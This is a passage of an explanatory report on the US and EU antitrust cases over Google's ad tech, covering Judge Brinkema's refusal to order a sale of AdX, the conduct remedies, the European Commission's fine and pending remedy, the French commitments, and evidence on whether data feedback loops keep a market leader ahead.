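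The government pointed to Google's compliance record. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken an earlier privacy settlement, and in 2024 the French competition authority fined it €250 million for breaking commitments in a dispute over paying for news. The Justice Department also calculated that decades of EU antitrust fines, totaling more than €8 billion, equaled about a month of the parent company's profits. Goel still conceded that Google would very probably comply with a court order.

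### Could anyone take AdX out of Google?

AdX runs on servers and internal software that Google also uses for Search, Gmail and YouTube. Google said the exchange relies on more than 100 million lines of this shared code, and that its ad systems handle about 55 million bid requests a second. A buyer would receive a copy of AdX and have to replace the servers and shared software it runs on.

The government's migration expert, Goranka Bjedov, estimated that the migration would take 18 months. Glenn Berntson, Google's senior engineer on the product, said it would take more than five years. Google cited earlier slow migrations. DoubleClick took seven years to move to Google's systems after the 2008 purchase, and LinkedIn gave up moving to Microsoft's public cloud after four years.

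Neither estimate was reliable. Bjedov had never worked as a software engineer and had not looked at the code. Jon Weissman, the government's other technical expert, had looked at it for 15 hours and gave no opinion on how long the work would take. Berntson knew the system far better, but he worked for Google, which opposed selling it.

Google's own earlier studies may have been more reliable, since its staff wrote them for executives and not for the trial. They set two years as the outer limit for moving AdX to a buyer. But Google's witnesses explained that the studies covered a simpler deal, in which the buyer would get contracts, customers and code, and would use the code as a guide for building its own exchange. Tim Craycroft, a Google vice-president, pointed out that the court would have no control over what the buyer built. The studies therefore show that Google could have handed over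 the business, but not whether publishers would have ended up with an exchange as good as AdX.

Douglas said that removing AdX as a competitor "scares" her because some other exchanges had failed to pay wikiHow and showed worse ads. At wikiHow, the chief executive, the chief operating officer and one engineer manage the advertising, while some of the large publishers that testified for the government have more than 100 people doing this work. A slow or faulty migration would hurt wikiHow much more than the Daily Mail.

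A sale also needs a buyer, and although Index Exchange, PubMatic and Kevel said they might be interested, none would commit. The first two already run exchanges, so a purchase by either would leave publishers with one fewer exchange to choose from. Kevel had five or six engineers building its first exchange. One witness, Avery, wanted AdX and DFP to go together, while another, Casale, said they had to go to different owners. At closing arguments in November 2025, the government's lawyer Julia Tarver Wood conceded that nobody had identified a buyer, according to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire*.

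### Why the judge refused a sale

On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema issued a two-page order that rejected all three structural proposals and accepted most of the conduct rules with changes (PPC Land, 2026). Her reasons stayed under seal until 16 September because the trial had involved confidential business information.

The judge accepted that she had to try to end Google's monopolies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026). Google had argued that this was not a proper aim. But Montoya reports that the judge thought a break-up too complex and too much work for Google, and that data sharing and links to rivals' products could achieve the same thing. The government had called that approach speculation that Google's power would "gradually erode". The judge answered that courts do not order sales to make certain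 that a monopolist will have no reason to break the law again.

She also faulted the government for not securing a buyer. Montoya objects that buyers in any acquisition need to inspect a business before they can sensibly commit. That is true of a firm price, but a judge who orders a sale without a likely buyer puts every publisher that uses the product at risk, and the interest of three smaller competitors did little to reduce that risk.

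The judge also agreed with Google that courts do not order divestiture in tying cases. Google had cited two cases in which the defendant kept both the tying and the tied products. In *International Salt* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld an order to offer salt machines on equal terms, and in a later case Kodak had to sell spare parts to independent repair firms at reasonable prices. Google argued that the government's reasoning would lead to a break-up in every tying case, because a company that ties two products always keeps some incentive to do it again.

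The government had found some cases that supported a sale. The 1948 *Paramount* decision went against film studios that had licensed popular films only in blocks with less popular ones. AT&T was broken up after using its control of local telephone exchanges against competitors in long-distance calls. Neither is a close match, because the studios' case also involved companies acting together and AT&T agreed to its break-up in a settlement. So the government had no clear example of a court forcing a single company to sell a product because it had tied that product to another. The AT&T break-up still shows that a sale can work for this kind of problem, and economists have since linked it to more innovation in telecoms.

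Delay was another worry. At closing arguments the judge asked about timetables and about enforcing a sale during appeals. Montoya does not list appeals among the reasons in the final opinion, but the conduct rules were the faster option. Google offered to build the main links within a year and estimated that the government's plan for AdX would take three and a half to five and a half years.

After this decision, the US antitrust agencies had failed in all three of their attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials against Amazon and Apple still ahead.

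### Will AI upset the market anyway?

Another of the judge's reasons for not breaking up Google was that she thought AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of open-web display ads, although she acknowledged that it had affected ad tech less than search. A long and risky separation would make less sense if the business might soon look very different.

Google had stressed this point, arguing that advertising was moving into AI chat and into ads that AI tailors to each page, and that AI was making it easier to shift budgets between kinds of ads. Casale had called AI-powered curation, in which exchanges assemble selected ad space for buyers, "bigger than header bidding". An advertising agency executive who testified for the government thought AdX might be obsolete in seven years. Google estimated that the court would not decide whether to order the later sale of DFP until almost a decade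 after the judgment.

The government drew the opposite conclusion about AI. It argued that AI had produced no substitute for an ad exchange or a publisher ad server, and several industry witnesses said that AI had not weakened Google's hold on either. AI products, including Google's, were also answering questions that used to lead readers to publishers' sites. Because Google was investing more in AI than its ad tech rivals could, the government expected AI to strengthen Google's position.

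AI can shrink a market without making it competitive. If people read fewer web pages, there are fewer ads to sell, but a newspaper still needs an ad server for the remaining ads and still pays AdX's fee on many of them. There is good evidence that publishers are losing traffic, and both sides relied on it. The evidence that AI is helping other companies take over Google's role in the ad tech stack is weaker, and comes largely from ad exchange executives speaking hopefully about their own products. Spending figures are inconclusive. The government said spending on open-web display had stayed stable, citing testimony from Google's economist, Lerner, and one of the government's experts. Google's figure for the decline since 2019 covers only impressions bought through AdWords.

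Uncertainty about technology is also a weak argument for rules over a sale. A rule that requires AdX to answer requests from Prebid is useful only while AdX and Prebid stay important, but selling AdX would change Google's incentives even if publishers switched to other software. AI does strengthen Google's narrower argument that a separation could take so long that the market would have changed before it was finished.

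### What Google has to do

The rules go beyond banning the old conduct. Google must build links from both AdX and DFP to Prebid, and AdX must send real-time bids to competing publisher ad servers. The U.S. Department of Justice says the court ordered this to break the tie between AdX and DFP.

Before the new rule, a newspaper that moved from DFP to Kevel would have lost AdX's live bids, and with them most of its AdWords revenue. Under the rule, Kevel's server can request a bid from AdX for each impression and get a response in time to use it.

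A newspaper that stays with DFP can let Prebid run the auction among all the exchanges. In the earlier variable-fee example, AdX saw a rival's offer of $1.05 and trimmed its fee to beat it. In a Prebid auction, AdX has to bid without seeing that offer. At its normal fee it would bid $1.00 and lose, and the newspaper would get $1.05. Google proposed that publishers choose whether to call AdX through Prebid or directly from DFP, and that DFP would hold no further auction among exchanges after Prebid had picked a winner.

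The judge also restricted AdWords, even though she had not found a monopoly in advertisers' tools. Without that restriction, Google could have let AdWords bypass AdX and buy directly from DFP, and publishers would have had the same reason as before to stay with DFP. Lerner had said Google should be free to do this. The ruling forbids a direct channel between AdWords and DFP. Montoya explains that AdWords also may not steer its bids to Google's own products unless advertisers' instructions about returns require it.

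That exception could be large. Many small advertisers tell AdWords what return they want and leave the rest to its software. Google argued at trial that its own chain of products gives those advertisers better returns, less delay and less fraud than separate products would. If it can show this for each impression, most AdWords money could keep going through AdX without breaking the rule. If the judge or her monitor asks for proof, Google will have to produce evidence that outsiders have never been able to examine.

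The data rules are meant to make it easier for publishers to change ad servers. Switching is slow partly because a newspaper has to rebuild the forecasts and settings that tell it how much space it has left to sell. Google proposed to give publishers their past records and settings from DFP, and to keep supplying AdX bid data to those that move to another ad server. It also offered to document how DFP makes its final choice of ad. Publishers could then check DFP's decisions but not change its code, which the government's plan would have allowed.

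A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will check that Google complies. Google agreed that the monitor could see its source code, data and documentation. The government was sceptical that such supervision works well. It quoted a 2021 article by three people involved in monitoring earlier antitrust decrees, including Nieh, Google's technical expert in this case. They wrote that companies tend "to do the least amount possible, consistent with arguable good faith".

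The decree will last six years and apply worldwide, with a possible extension if Google has not met its terms, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* (2026). Google had wanted it to cover only the United States. The judge expects the rules to be working within 15 months, which could leave publishers fewer than five years with all of them in force. Five years is long enough for a newspaper to switch ad servers if a good alternative exists, but building one is harder, since DFP handles 100 times as many ad requests a day as Kevel does.

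Much of the remedy came from Google's own proposals. Montoya calls the rules mostly uncontroversial. The department says its trial team extracted them, because Google's executives kept making new promises on the witness stand and Google added more after the trial. Google first offered three years of supervision and eventually offered six. It is hard to know how much the threat of a sale mattered, but without it Google would have had little reason to offer this much.

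### What the ruling leaves out

The decree does not cover DV360, which the liability ruling placed outside the monopolised markets. The decree therefore does not forbid Google from repeating Project Poirot and lowering DV360's bids on rival exchanges.

The decree covers open-web display ads that publishers sell through auctions, plus some automated direct deals. It excludes video ads, ads in apps, social media ads and connected television, as well as AdSense and AdMob, Google's services for smaller websites and for apps. This scope stays close to what the government proved at trial, but it leaves Google free to use the arrangements it prefers in the fastest-growing kinds of advertising.

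Judge Brinkema rejected almost all the terms meant to protect customers and competitors from retaliation. PPC Land reported that Teads, an ad tech company that sued Google in August 2026, warned its investors that Google, its largest trading partner, could retaliate over the suit. A publisher that complains to the monitor may also fear retaliation.

The ruling also leaves AdX's 20% fee alone, and Craycroft had refused on the stand to commit to changing it. The court is relying on competition to lower the fee. Using calculations by one of the government's experts, Lerner estimated that ending Unified Pricing Rules alone would cut it to 16.6%. The newspaper selling space to a shoe shop in the first section would then receive $7.09 per thousand impressions instead of $6.80. Google dropped Unified Pricing Rules in December 2025, but nine months later PPC Land still put the fee at about 20%.

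### Arguing over the wording

The judge told both sides to draft a single final judgment together and, where they disagreed, to set out each version without argument. They filed 41 pages on 2 October 2026. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) describes pages of competing phrases in square brackets.

Both sides agree that Google will build an adapter through which a "Qualified Prebid Instance" can request bids from AdX. To qualify, a copy of Prebid must include Google's published integration code, and its operator may not alter it in ways that force changes at Google's end or weaken the information passing between the two. The condition sounds reasonable, but it could lead to disputes because Google may be the first to claim that an operator's version of Prebid violates it.

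The government wants Google to open AdX to rivals within six months, and Google wants twelve. If the decree's six-year term and the compliance period start together, the extra six months would let AdX keep its old position for another twelfth of the term. Outside the United States, Google's wording would allow up to 24 months, a third of the term, and longer where local law requires it. The judge had already decided that the order would apply worldwide, so Google is now contesting how soon it must comply abroad.

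The parties also disagree about the monitor's powers and about who may use which data. The government wrote a section on enforcement that Google left out as unnecessary. Google added a sentence stating that the rules on AdWords do not rest on any finding that it has market power. That sentence would not hurt Google under this decree, and it could help when private plaintiffs or other regulators challenge AdWords.

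Judge Brinkema had not signed a final judgment when Rijo wrote on 6 October, and on 20 October EconoTimes still described it as forthcoming. Most of its terms will take effect 60 days after she enters it. Google announced in *Our remedies proposal in the DOJ ad tech case* (2025) that it would appeal the finding that it broke the law. The Justice Department has said only that it is considering its options, which Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* interprets as leaving open a challenge to the judge's refusal to order a sale.

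## The EU case against Google's ad tech

The European Commission opened an investigation of Google's ad tech in June 2021, a year and a half before the US government sued. The complainants were the European Publishers Council, which represents large news and media groups, the ad tech company Equativ and the campaign group Movement for an Open Web. On 5 September 2025, less than three weeks before Judge Brinkema's trial on remedies, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abuses that began by 2014 and, in its view, were still going on. It set out its main findings in *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* (2025).

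The Commission based the fine on AdX's revenue in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It then added 60% because Google had broken the rules before, PYMNTS reported, citing Bloomberg. That increase makes up more than €1 billion of the total. Angela Mills Wade, who runs the European Publishers Council, still expected Google to "write off the fine as a cost of business". Campaigners later estimated Google's total EU revenue at €288 million a day, which would make the fine equal to about ten days' revenue. The decision could cost Google more in national courts, which must accept it as proof that the conduct took place and was illegal when publishers or rivals sue for damages.

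### Did the EU reach the buying tools?

The Commission found Google dominant in publisher ad servers, as the US court had. It also found Google dominant in automated buying tools for the open web, where the US claim had failed. It treated ad exchanges as a separate market but made no finding of dominance there.

| Part of the ad tech stack | Judge Brinkema, April 2025 | European Commission, September 2025 |
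|---|---|---|
| Publisher ad server (DFP) | Monopoly | Dominant |
| Ad exchange (AdX) | Monopoly | No finding of dominance |
| Google Ads (formerly AdWords) | Government failed to prove its market | Dominant, together with DV360 |
| DV360 | Outside the monopolised markets | Dominant, together with Google Ads |

Judge Brinkema rejected the US government's market for advertisers' tools because it left out Instagram. The European Commission defined its market differently in its full decision, *Google* (2025), but also left out Instagram. It grouped Google Ads with the more complex tools that large advertisers use, partly because Google's own products blurred the line between the two, and excluded tools for buying space on their owner's own sites and apps.

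The Commission then considered whether the excluded tools put competitive pressure on Google from outside the market. Even a product that is not a close substitute can do this if enough customers would switch to it after a price rise. After 17 pages of analysis, the Commission concluded that the pressure was too weak. It also found that advertisers and media agencies could not avoid dealing with Google, and that the links between Google's products gave its buying tools a significant advantage in user data.

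The US evidence about an advertiser who moved spending to Instagram weighs against Google being dominant, but Google could still be dominant if most advertisers kept buying open-web ads through it, whatever they spent on Instagram. Google's appeal to the EU's General Court has 17 points and challenges both the market definition and the finding of dominance, according to Digiday's *The EC further pushes to rein-in Google's ad tech monopoly*.

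### Two ways of favouring AdX

The first abuse was in Google's ad server, DFP, which favoured AdX when it chose between ads. For example, it gave AdX the best rival bid in advance, an advantage known as Last Look. The second abuse was in the buying tools. Google Ads mostly avoided competing exchanges, and DV360 lowered the bids it sent them, as Digiday explained when the Commission published its decision in January 2026.

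The two authorities disagree about the DV360 conduct itself. Judge Brinkema accepted Project Poirot's bid cuts as a reasonable way to protect advertisers. The Commission thought Google was discouraging header bidding and steering spending to AdX. Both could be right, because a lower bid can save an advertiser money and also hurt AdX's competitors. But EU law gives a dominant firm a special responsibility not to restrict competition, so once the Commission had found DV360 dominant, the harm to other exchanges counted against Google.

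The Commission also had less need to argue about AdX's market share, because a dominant firm can break Article 102 by restricting competition in a market it does not dominate. Google's dominance in ad servers and buying tools was enough for the Commission to condemn the effects on exchanges. But Judge Brinkema had to decide whether AdX itself had monopoly power, which was one of the harder parts of her ruling.

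The two abuses the Commission announced do not include the tie between AdX and DFP, which was central to the US case. In 2021, the French competition authority had already condemned Google's limits on using AdX with other ad servers.

### The conflict of interest

Both abuses follow from Google's position on every side of the sale. The shoe shop in the first section pays $10 per thousand impressions. Google's buying tool keeps $1.50 and, if it buys through AdX, the exchange keeps another $1.70. A rival exchange that charged 10% would take 85 cents, so the newspaper would get 85 cents more, or the shop could pay less for the same space. Google works for both the shop and the newspaper, but it would lose its $1.70 if the sale went through the rival.

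Ari Paparo, a former Google executive, made a similar point in his 2025 book *Yield*, quoted in PPC Land (2026). He saw nothing ethically complicated about Google adjusting its search advertising system to raise revenue, because Google owns the space it sells there. But in ad tech Google stands between two customers, and he wrote that changing the auction means "putting your finger on the scale".

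Google replied that serving both sides was not unusual. Dan Taylor, its vice-president for global ads, argued that many companies do so because it connects advertisers and publishers more efficiently. Taylor (2023) pointed out in *The European Commission announcement about our advertising technology* that a typical large publisher uses six platforms to sell its ads, which shows that publishers have a choice of exchanges. But they generally use only one ad server, which decides which of the six platforms wins each sale.

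The Commission accepted that other companies combine these roles, but found that Google's integration went far beyond the norm in other industries. It saw a special structural risk that the harm would continue (Crofts, 2026, *Google's adtech structure holds 'special risk' of reoffending, EU antitrust decision says*). Google denied having any "special ability" to favour its own services. The theory depends on dominance as well as integration, since a small company with the same conflict of interest would lose customers who suspected it of cheating them.

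When the Commission formally charged Google in June 2023, it took the preliminary view that "only the mandatory divestment by Google of part of its services" would solve the problem, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Following Suit*. A conduct rule can stop DFP from showing AdX a rival's bid, but Google would still earn more whenever AdX won and could look for another way to help it. Officials also said that Google had continued its behaviour in a different form after earlier fines and orders to stop, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

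The Commission can order a sale only if it shows that no conduct rule would be equally effective, or that any equally effective rule would burden Google more than a sale. The law firm Loyens & Loeff counted only two earlier uses of structural remedies in EU antitrust cases, one involving the Austrian recycling company ARA and the other the energy companies ENI and RWE. Those companies had offered to sell assets, whereas Google is fighting a sale.

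### The French experiment

France had already tried conduct rules. In June 2021 its competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2021), fined Google €220 million after complaints from the publishers News Corp, Rossel La Voix and Le Figaro, although Le Figaro later withdrew its complaint. The authority objected that DFP gave AdX the prices offered by competing exchanges, and that AdX worked only partially with other companies' ad servers. Google did not dispute the facts and settled.

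Google made five commitments. It would:

1. give rival exchanges fair access to information about DFP's auctions;
2. leave them free to negotiate special terms with publishers;
3. stop AdX from using their prices in ways they could not copy;
4. keep the technical connections stable;
5. give publishers with another ad server real-time access to AdX's advertisers.

Google also promised to give publishers at least three months' notice of changes they would have to adopt, and to remove fees for using other companies' platforms, according to News Media Alliance's *Google's Settlement with the French Authorities Offers a Glimpse of Hope*. A trustee paid by Google would check that it complied. The commitments lasted three years. Fortune (2021) reported that Isabelle de Silva, the authority's president, said Google intended to apply some of them worldwide.

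The trustee reported to the authority, so outsiders know little about how well the commitments worked. The US case provides some evidence about the fifth commitment. Google was to carry it out by changing existing products, including AdX Direct, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *regarding practices implemented in the online advertising sector* (2021). Judge Brinkema's 2025 opinion described AdX Direct as a crude connection without live bids. Later that year Google offered in the US to give rival ad servers real-time bids from AdX, and in 2026 she ordered it to do so. So either the French solution worked badly or Google did not extend it to American publishers.

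The third commitment required little change from Google because it had already given up Last Look in 2019. The French authority had noticed that AdX had privileged access to a large share of advertisers' money, but none of the five commitments required AdWords to bid more widely. They also left Unified Pricing Rules, Google's limits on publishers' minimum prices, in place. Google let publishers set custom prices for ads in sensitive categories, as announced in *Some changes to our ad technology*, but kept the general rule until December 2025.

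Google later listed the French decision among the alleged procedural errors in the EU investigation. The Commission went ahead, and found that Google's abuses had continued throughout the three years of the French commitments. That doesn't prove that Google broke those commitments, because the Commission's case also covered the buying tools. The French experience is good evidence that narrow rules leave a company room to favour itself elsewhere, but weaker evidence against broad rules like Judge Brinkema's, which also cover pricing and AdWords.

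### Google's offer and the Commission's delay

The Commission's September 2025 decision told Google to stop favouring its own services and gave it 60 days to propose a way of ending its conflicts of interest, but did not order a sale. Google filed its plan in November, and ARY News' *Google offers EU to change adtech policy, no divestment* described it as broadly similar to the company's US offer. Under the plan, publishers could set different minimum prices for different bidders, and Google's tools would work better with those of other companies. According to PPC Land, Google also offered to send real-time AdX bids to rival ad servers, to accept three years of supervision by a trustee, and not to bring back First Look or Last Look. Google argued that a break-up would harm thousands of European publishers and advertisers who use its tools, and asked for a solution consistent across Europe,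 the United States and the rest of the world.

Damien Geradin, the lawyer who filed the European Publishers Council's complaint, called the proposed rules "entirely useless". The competition law blog Chillin'Competition (2025) objected to the procedure, arguing that asking an offender to design its own remedy helps nobody, including the offender. It cited the Google Shopping case, in which the Commission let Google choose how to comply in 2017 and rivals disputed the result for years. A company in that position has a reason to offer as little as the regulator might accept, but it does not know how much that is.

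The Commission's position softened. On the day of the fine, Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said a structural remedy appeared to be the only effective one "at this stage". In November she called Google's proposals "a little bit more serious" than before, according to Bloomberg's *EU's Ribera Weighs 'Serious' Google Offer in Ad Tech Probe* (2025). PYMNTS reported that she also said a partial sale "has never been" the only remedy under consideration. That seems inconsistent with the Commission's 2023 statement.

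The Commission asked hundreds of companies and other interested parties about Google's plan. In March 2026 it extended the deadline for Google to put measures in place, to give itself time to study the plan further. In September 2026 it was still studying the plan and had given no date for a decision, according to Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026). Under the EU treaties an appeal does not by itself suspend a Commission decision, so Google still has to comply. But the order to end the conflict of interest has little practical effect until the Commission decides which measures would do that.

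The US refusal to order a sale made one in Europe less likely. Google's buying tools, exchange and ad server run as a single global system, so a sale limited to Europe would divide a business whose customers trade across the Atlantic. Several people involved in the complaints privately told Politico they no longer saw a workable way to carry out such a sale, according to The Next Web's *Brussels said only a breakup would fix Google's ad tech*. Tim Cowen, a lawyer for one complainant, said the critical issue was non-discrimination. Anthony Whelan, who heads the Commission's competition department, called structural remedies "very difficult" where companies have already invested.

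President Trump also responded to the fine by threatening retaliation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which, according to Pinsent Masons, allows tariffs against countries that treat American companies unfairly. Ava Lee of the campaign group People vs Big Tech told Euractiv that the Commission was failing to enforce its own laws for fear of tariffs. Whelan said that the case would be hard whatever the state of transatlantic relations. The technical obstacles support his view, but they don't explain why the Commission had still not ruled ten months after Google filed its plan, when Judge Brinkema had already heard evidence on very similar proposals.

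### How different are the two cures?

The Justice Department, the Commission's closest American counterpart, also wanted a sale but could not order one itself. The Commission can order a sale, though no EU judge has yet considered whether one would be lawful here. The two cases therefore don't establish that Europe prefers break-ups and America prefers rules.

EU and US legal standards differ more clearly on liability than on remedies. EU law let the Commission condemn self-preferencing by name and count harm in a market that Google did not dominate. In the US case, Judge Brinkema found a break-up "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in Kirkwood 2026, *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*). The Commission would have to show that a break-up is both realistic and needed, because EU law allows a structural remedy only if it is necessary and proportionate.

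The US decree makes that harder to show because its rules are due to apply worldwide. Google can argue that European publishers will soon have the protection they need, and that the Commission should at least wait for the results. According to Crofts (2026), in *Google's US adtech win gives EU new remedy headache*, the Commission must now either accept the same solution or risk a backlash from Washington. But the US decree does not cover DV360, whose lower bids on rival exchanges were part of the abuse the Commission found. Even if the Commission gives up on a sale, it will need broader rules than Judge Brinkema's.

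## Does data keep a leader ahead?

The European Commission counted user data among the advantages of Google's buying tools. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Brinkema found that scale and data had improved the models behind Google's bids.

The shoe shop from the first section pays $2 for a click, and one reader in 200 clicks on average. Suppose half the readers have recently looked at shoes and click once in 125 impressions, while the other half click once in 500. Leaving fees aside, a thousand impressions are worth $16 to the shop from the first group and $4 from the second. A buying tool that can't tell the groups apart bids $10 per thousand for everybody. A tool that can tell them apart bids $11 for the first group and wins all of it. It leaves the second group to the other tool, which pays $10 for impressions worth $4. The other tool will soon lower its bids because its ads do badly,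 and then it will win even less.

The winner also learns who clicked, which improves its next estimate. In this data feedback loop, more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Winning through better prediction is lawful, and the judge found no monopoly in the buying tools where Google's data helped most. But the strength of the loop matters for remedies, because a company that gained its lead illegally can keep it after the illegal conduct stops if the loop is strong, whereas rivals can catch up once they get a fair chance to compete if it is weak.

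### What the UK study measured

The most detailed public measurements come from *Online platforms and digital advertising* (2020), a year-long study of Google and Facebook by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA can require companies to hand over their records. *Opening the Black Box* (2020), by Thornton, Jenkins and colleagues at the CMA, explains the main calculations.

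Ad companies use third-party cookies, small files stored in a browser, to recognise the same person on different websites. In the summer of 2019, Google ran a worldwide trial in which it ignored these cookies for randomly chosen ad impressions and used them as normal for the rest. The CMA obtained the UK results, which covered a few million impressions, and estimated that publishers earned about 70% less without the cookies. At that rate, a newspaper that normally receives $6.80 per thousand impressions would get about $2. The loss was larger for browsers with older cookies, because ad companies had had more time to build a profile of the user, and smaller for Safari and Firefox, which already limited tracking.

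The trial shows what one publisher loses when its competitors still have cookies. Advertisers could move their money to impressions where they still knew something about the reader. If cookies disappeared everywhere, many advertisers would probably place ads based on the subject of the page instead. So 70% is too high an estimate of what publishers as a group would lose.

Google later planned to replace third-party cookies in Chrome with its own set of tools, the Privacy Sandbox. Tests between November 2023 and June 2024 found that publishers still earned around 30% less per impression, as PPC Land reported in *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results*. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier one because only the later test supplied a substitute for cookies. Google abandoned the plan in April 2025.

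Both tests show that information about readers is worth a lot of money, but neither measures Google's own advantage, because other ad companies use third-party cookies too. Google and Facebook also collect data on their own services. The CMA's *Appendix F* found that they limited the detailed data outsiders could collect there, and that this gave them a competitive advantage. A newspaper that lost cookies would lose much of what it could tell advertisers about its readers, while Google would still have its data from Search and YouTube.

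The CMA collected every query that people in the UK typed into Google and Bing during one week in 2020, between three and four billion searches. Among the queries that each search engine had seen only once or twice, 1% of Google's also appeared in Bing's data, while 31.5% of Bing's appeared in Google's. The CMA concluded that a lack of comparable data was probably a key limit on other search engines' ability to compete, because past clicks help a search engine most when a query is unusual.

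Some of that gap exists simply because Google handles more than 90% of UK searches, so it will see most queries that Bing sees, while Bing will miss most of those that Google sees. The comparison shows that Google has much more data, but not how much that data improves its results. Google also learns very little from a query it has seen only twice, though its records go back much further than a week.

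The CMA also found that advertisers paid 30–40% more per click on Google than on Bing for the same queries. Clicks on Google might be worth more, so the CMA compared what advertisers paid with what they had bid. On Google they paid a larger share of their bids, by 10–20% on desktop computers and 20–30% on phones. This is good evidence that Google had market power in search advertising, but data is only one possible source of that power.

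In ad tech, the results were more favorable to Google. The CMA found that Google's tools kept about 30% of an advertiser's money when both the buying tool and the exchange were Google's, roughly in line with estimates for the whole market. Judge Brinkema later found that Google's exchange, AdX, charged twice as much as rival exchanges. Both findings can be right, because the CMA added up the fees along the whole chain and she looked only at the exchange.

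Publishers also suspected that Google Ads used its data to predict when other bids would be low, and then paid publishers as little as possible. The CMA measured the gap between Google's winning bids and the next-highest bids, and found no clear sign of this. The gap was smaller for Google than for other buyers in pence but larger as a percentage, possibly because Google Ads tends to buy cheaper ad space.

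The CMA concluded that Google and Facebook both had market power, and that ordinary competition law was not enough to deal with it. They earned about 80% of the £14 billion spent on digital advertising in the UK in 2019, according to SCL's *CMA publishes final report on online platforms and digital advertising market study* (2020). The CMA put more weight on network effects for Facebook, since people join a social network because their friends are there. It recommended a new regulator with a code of conduct for the largest platforms and powers to open their markets to competitors.

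### When a data lead lasts

A data feedback loop doesn't have to end in monopoly. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) distinguish two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, a company pools data from all its customers, as when one person's click improves a search engine's results for the next. In within-user learning, the product adapts to one customer, as when a music app learns somebody's taste.

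Across-user learning gives a company with more customers a better product for everyone, including people who have never used it. Within-user learning doesn't put a newcomer at a disadvantage with new customers, but the leader's existing customers lose something when they switch. Hagiu and Wright argue in a shorter article, *Data-enabled learning*, that data usually locks customers in less than ordinary network effects do. A messaging app with no users is useless even if its software is good, whereas a search engine with a tenth of the leader's data may still answer most questions well.

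How much a tenth of the data matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that a product's error rate falls as a power of the amount of data, D:

error = c × D^(−b)

Here c is a constant, and b measures how much the data helps. If b is 0.1, ten times the data cuts the error by 21%, because 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79. If b is 0.3, it cuts the error by 50%. A rival with a tenth of the leader's data would therefore make 26% more errors than the leader if b is 0.1, and twice as many if b is 0.3. To halve its errors, the rival would need about ten times as much data if b is 0.3, but more than a thousand times as much if b is 0.1.

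A small b makes a lead hard to close with data, but it also makes the lead less valuable. If the leader gets one answer in 100 wrong, a rival that makes 26% more errors gets 1.26 wrong, and few customers will notice. If the leader gets 40 wrong, the rival gets about 50 wrong, and many customers will notice.

Data protects a leader less if it goes out of date. Suppose a leader has collected data for ten years, and a newcomer then attracts just as many users. If old data stays useful for ever, after one year the newcomer has one year's worth and the leader has eleven. With b at 0.1, the newcomer makes 27% more errors. If data is useful only for a year, the newcomer has caught up completely, though attracting as many users as the leader is the hard part.

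Rivals may also be able to buy or copy the data, or find a substitute. And better quality has to attract customers, or the loop stops. Suppose 10% more data makes a product 1% better, which brings in 2% more users. Those users bring 2% more data, which brings another 0.4% more users, and so on. The total gain in users is only about 2.5%. If the same 1% improvement brought 12% more users, each round would be larger than the one before, and the leader would take over the market.

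Economists disagree about what a regulator should do when the loop is strong. Hagiu and Wright warn that making a leader share its data can hurt customers. Sharing could, for example, make companies compete less hard for early customers, because they would have to give away what they learned from them. Other economists, whose model Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) describe in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, expect a market without sharing to stagnate. A small firm won't invest in a better product if the leader can use its data to copy the improvement more cheaply, and without that competition the leader has less reason to improve its own product. Which effect is larger depends on how much the data improves the product.

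### Testing the loop in search

Search is the best place to test whether data keeps a leader ahead, because researchers can vary the amount of data and measure the results. Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020 Cliqz ran the same software on twelve amounts of its own data, from 0.1% to all of it. The researchers took 5,000 queries, from very common to very rare, and had people rate the results for about 500 of those queries without knowing which search engine had produced each result.

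For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving at about 20% of its data, and raters thought they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the searches, the results were still improving when Cliqz used all its data, and they were much worse than Google's. The test probably understates the value of data, because Cliqz did not retrain its software on the smaller amounts. But it can't show whether Cliqz, which closed soon after the experiment, would have matched Google with Google's data, since better software may explain part of Google's lead on rare queries.

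How much rare queries matter depends partly on the size of the search engine. Most of the rare queries at Cliqz came up about once a week. A query that is rare there may be common at a bigger search engine, so the 74% partly reflects how small Cliqz was. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38.7% of searches at Bing were for queries typed fewer than 100 times in a year.

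Allcott and colleagues used Bing's records to estimate how much Bing would gain from more data. For a year, they followed almost 44,000 queries that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. To separate learning from other changes, such as people losing interest in a news story, they counted only the improvement that came from Bing changing its top result. Each doubling of the data added roughly the same amount to the click rate. They estimated that with Google's data, Bing's click rate would have risen from 23.5% to 24.8%.

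That gain is small for so much data, since Google has about eight times Bing's share of US desktop searches. If every search without a click on the top result counts as an error, Bing's error rate would fall from 76.5% to 75.2%, a cut of less than 2%. In the power-law example, eight times the data cuts errors by 19% even when b is only 0.1. This comparison understates the effect of data, because many searches would never lead to a click on the top result however good the results were. People sometimes find what they need without clicking, or want to compare several sites. Even so, the estimated gain is far smaller than a runaway loop would produce.

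The same researchers then tested whether better results would win users. They recruited 2,354 people, almost all Google users, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. When they asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept using it after the payments ended. Many said Bing was better than they had expected.

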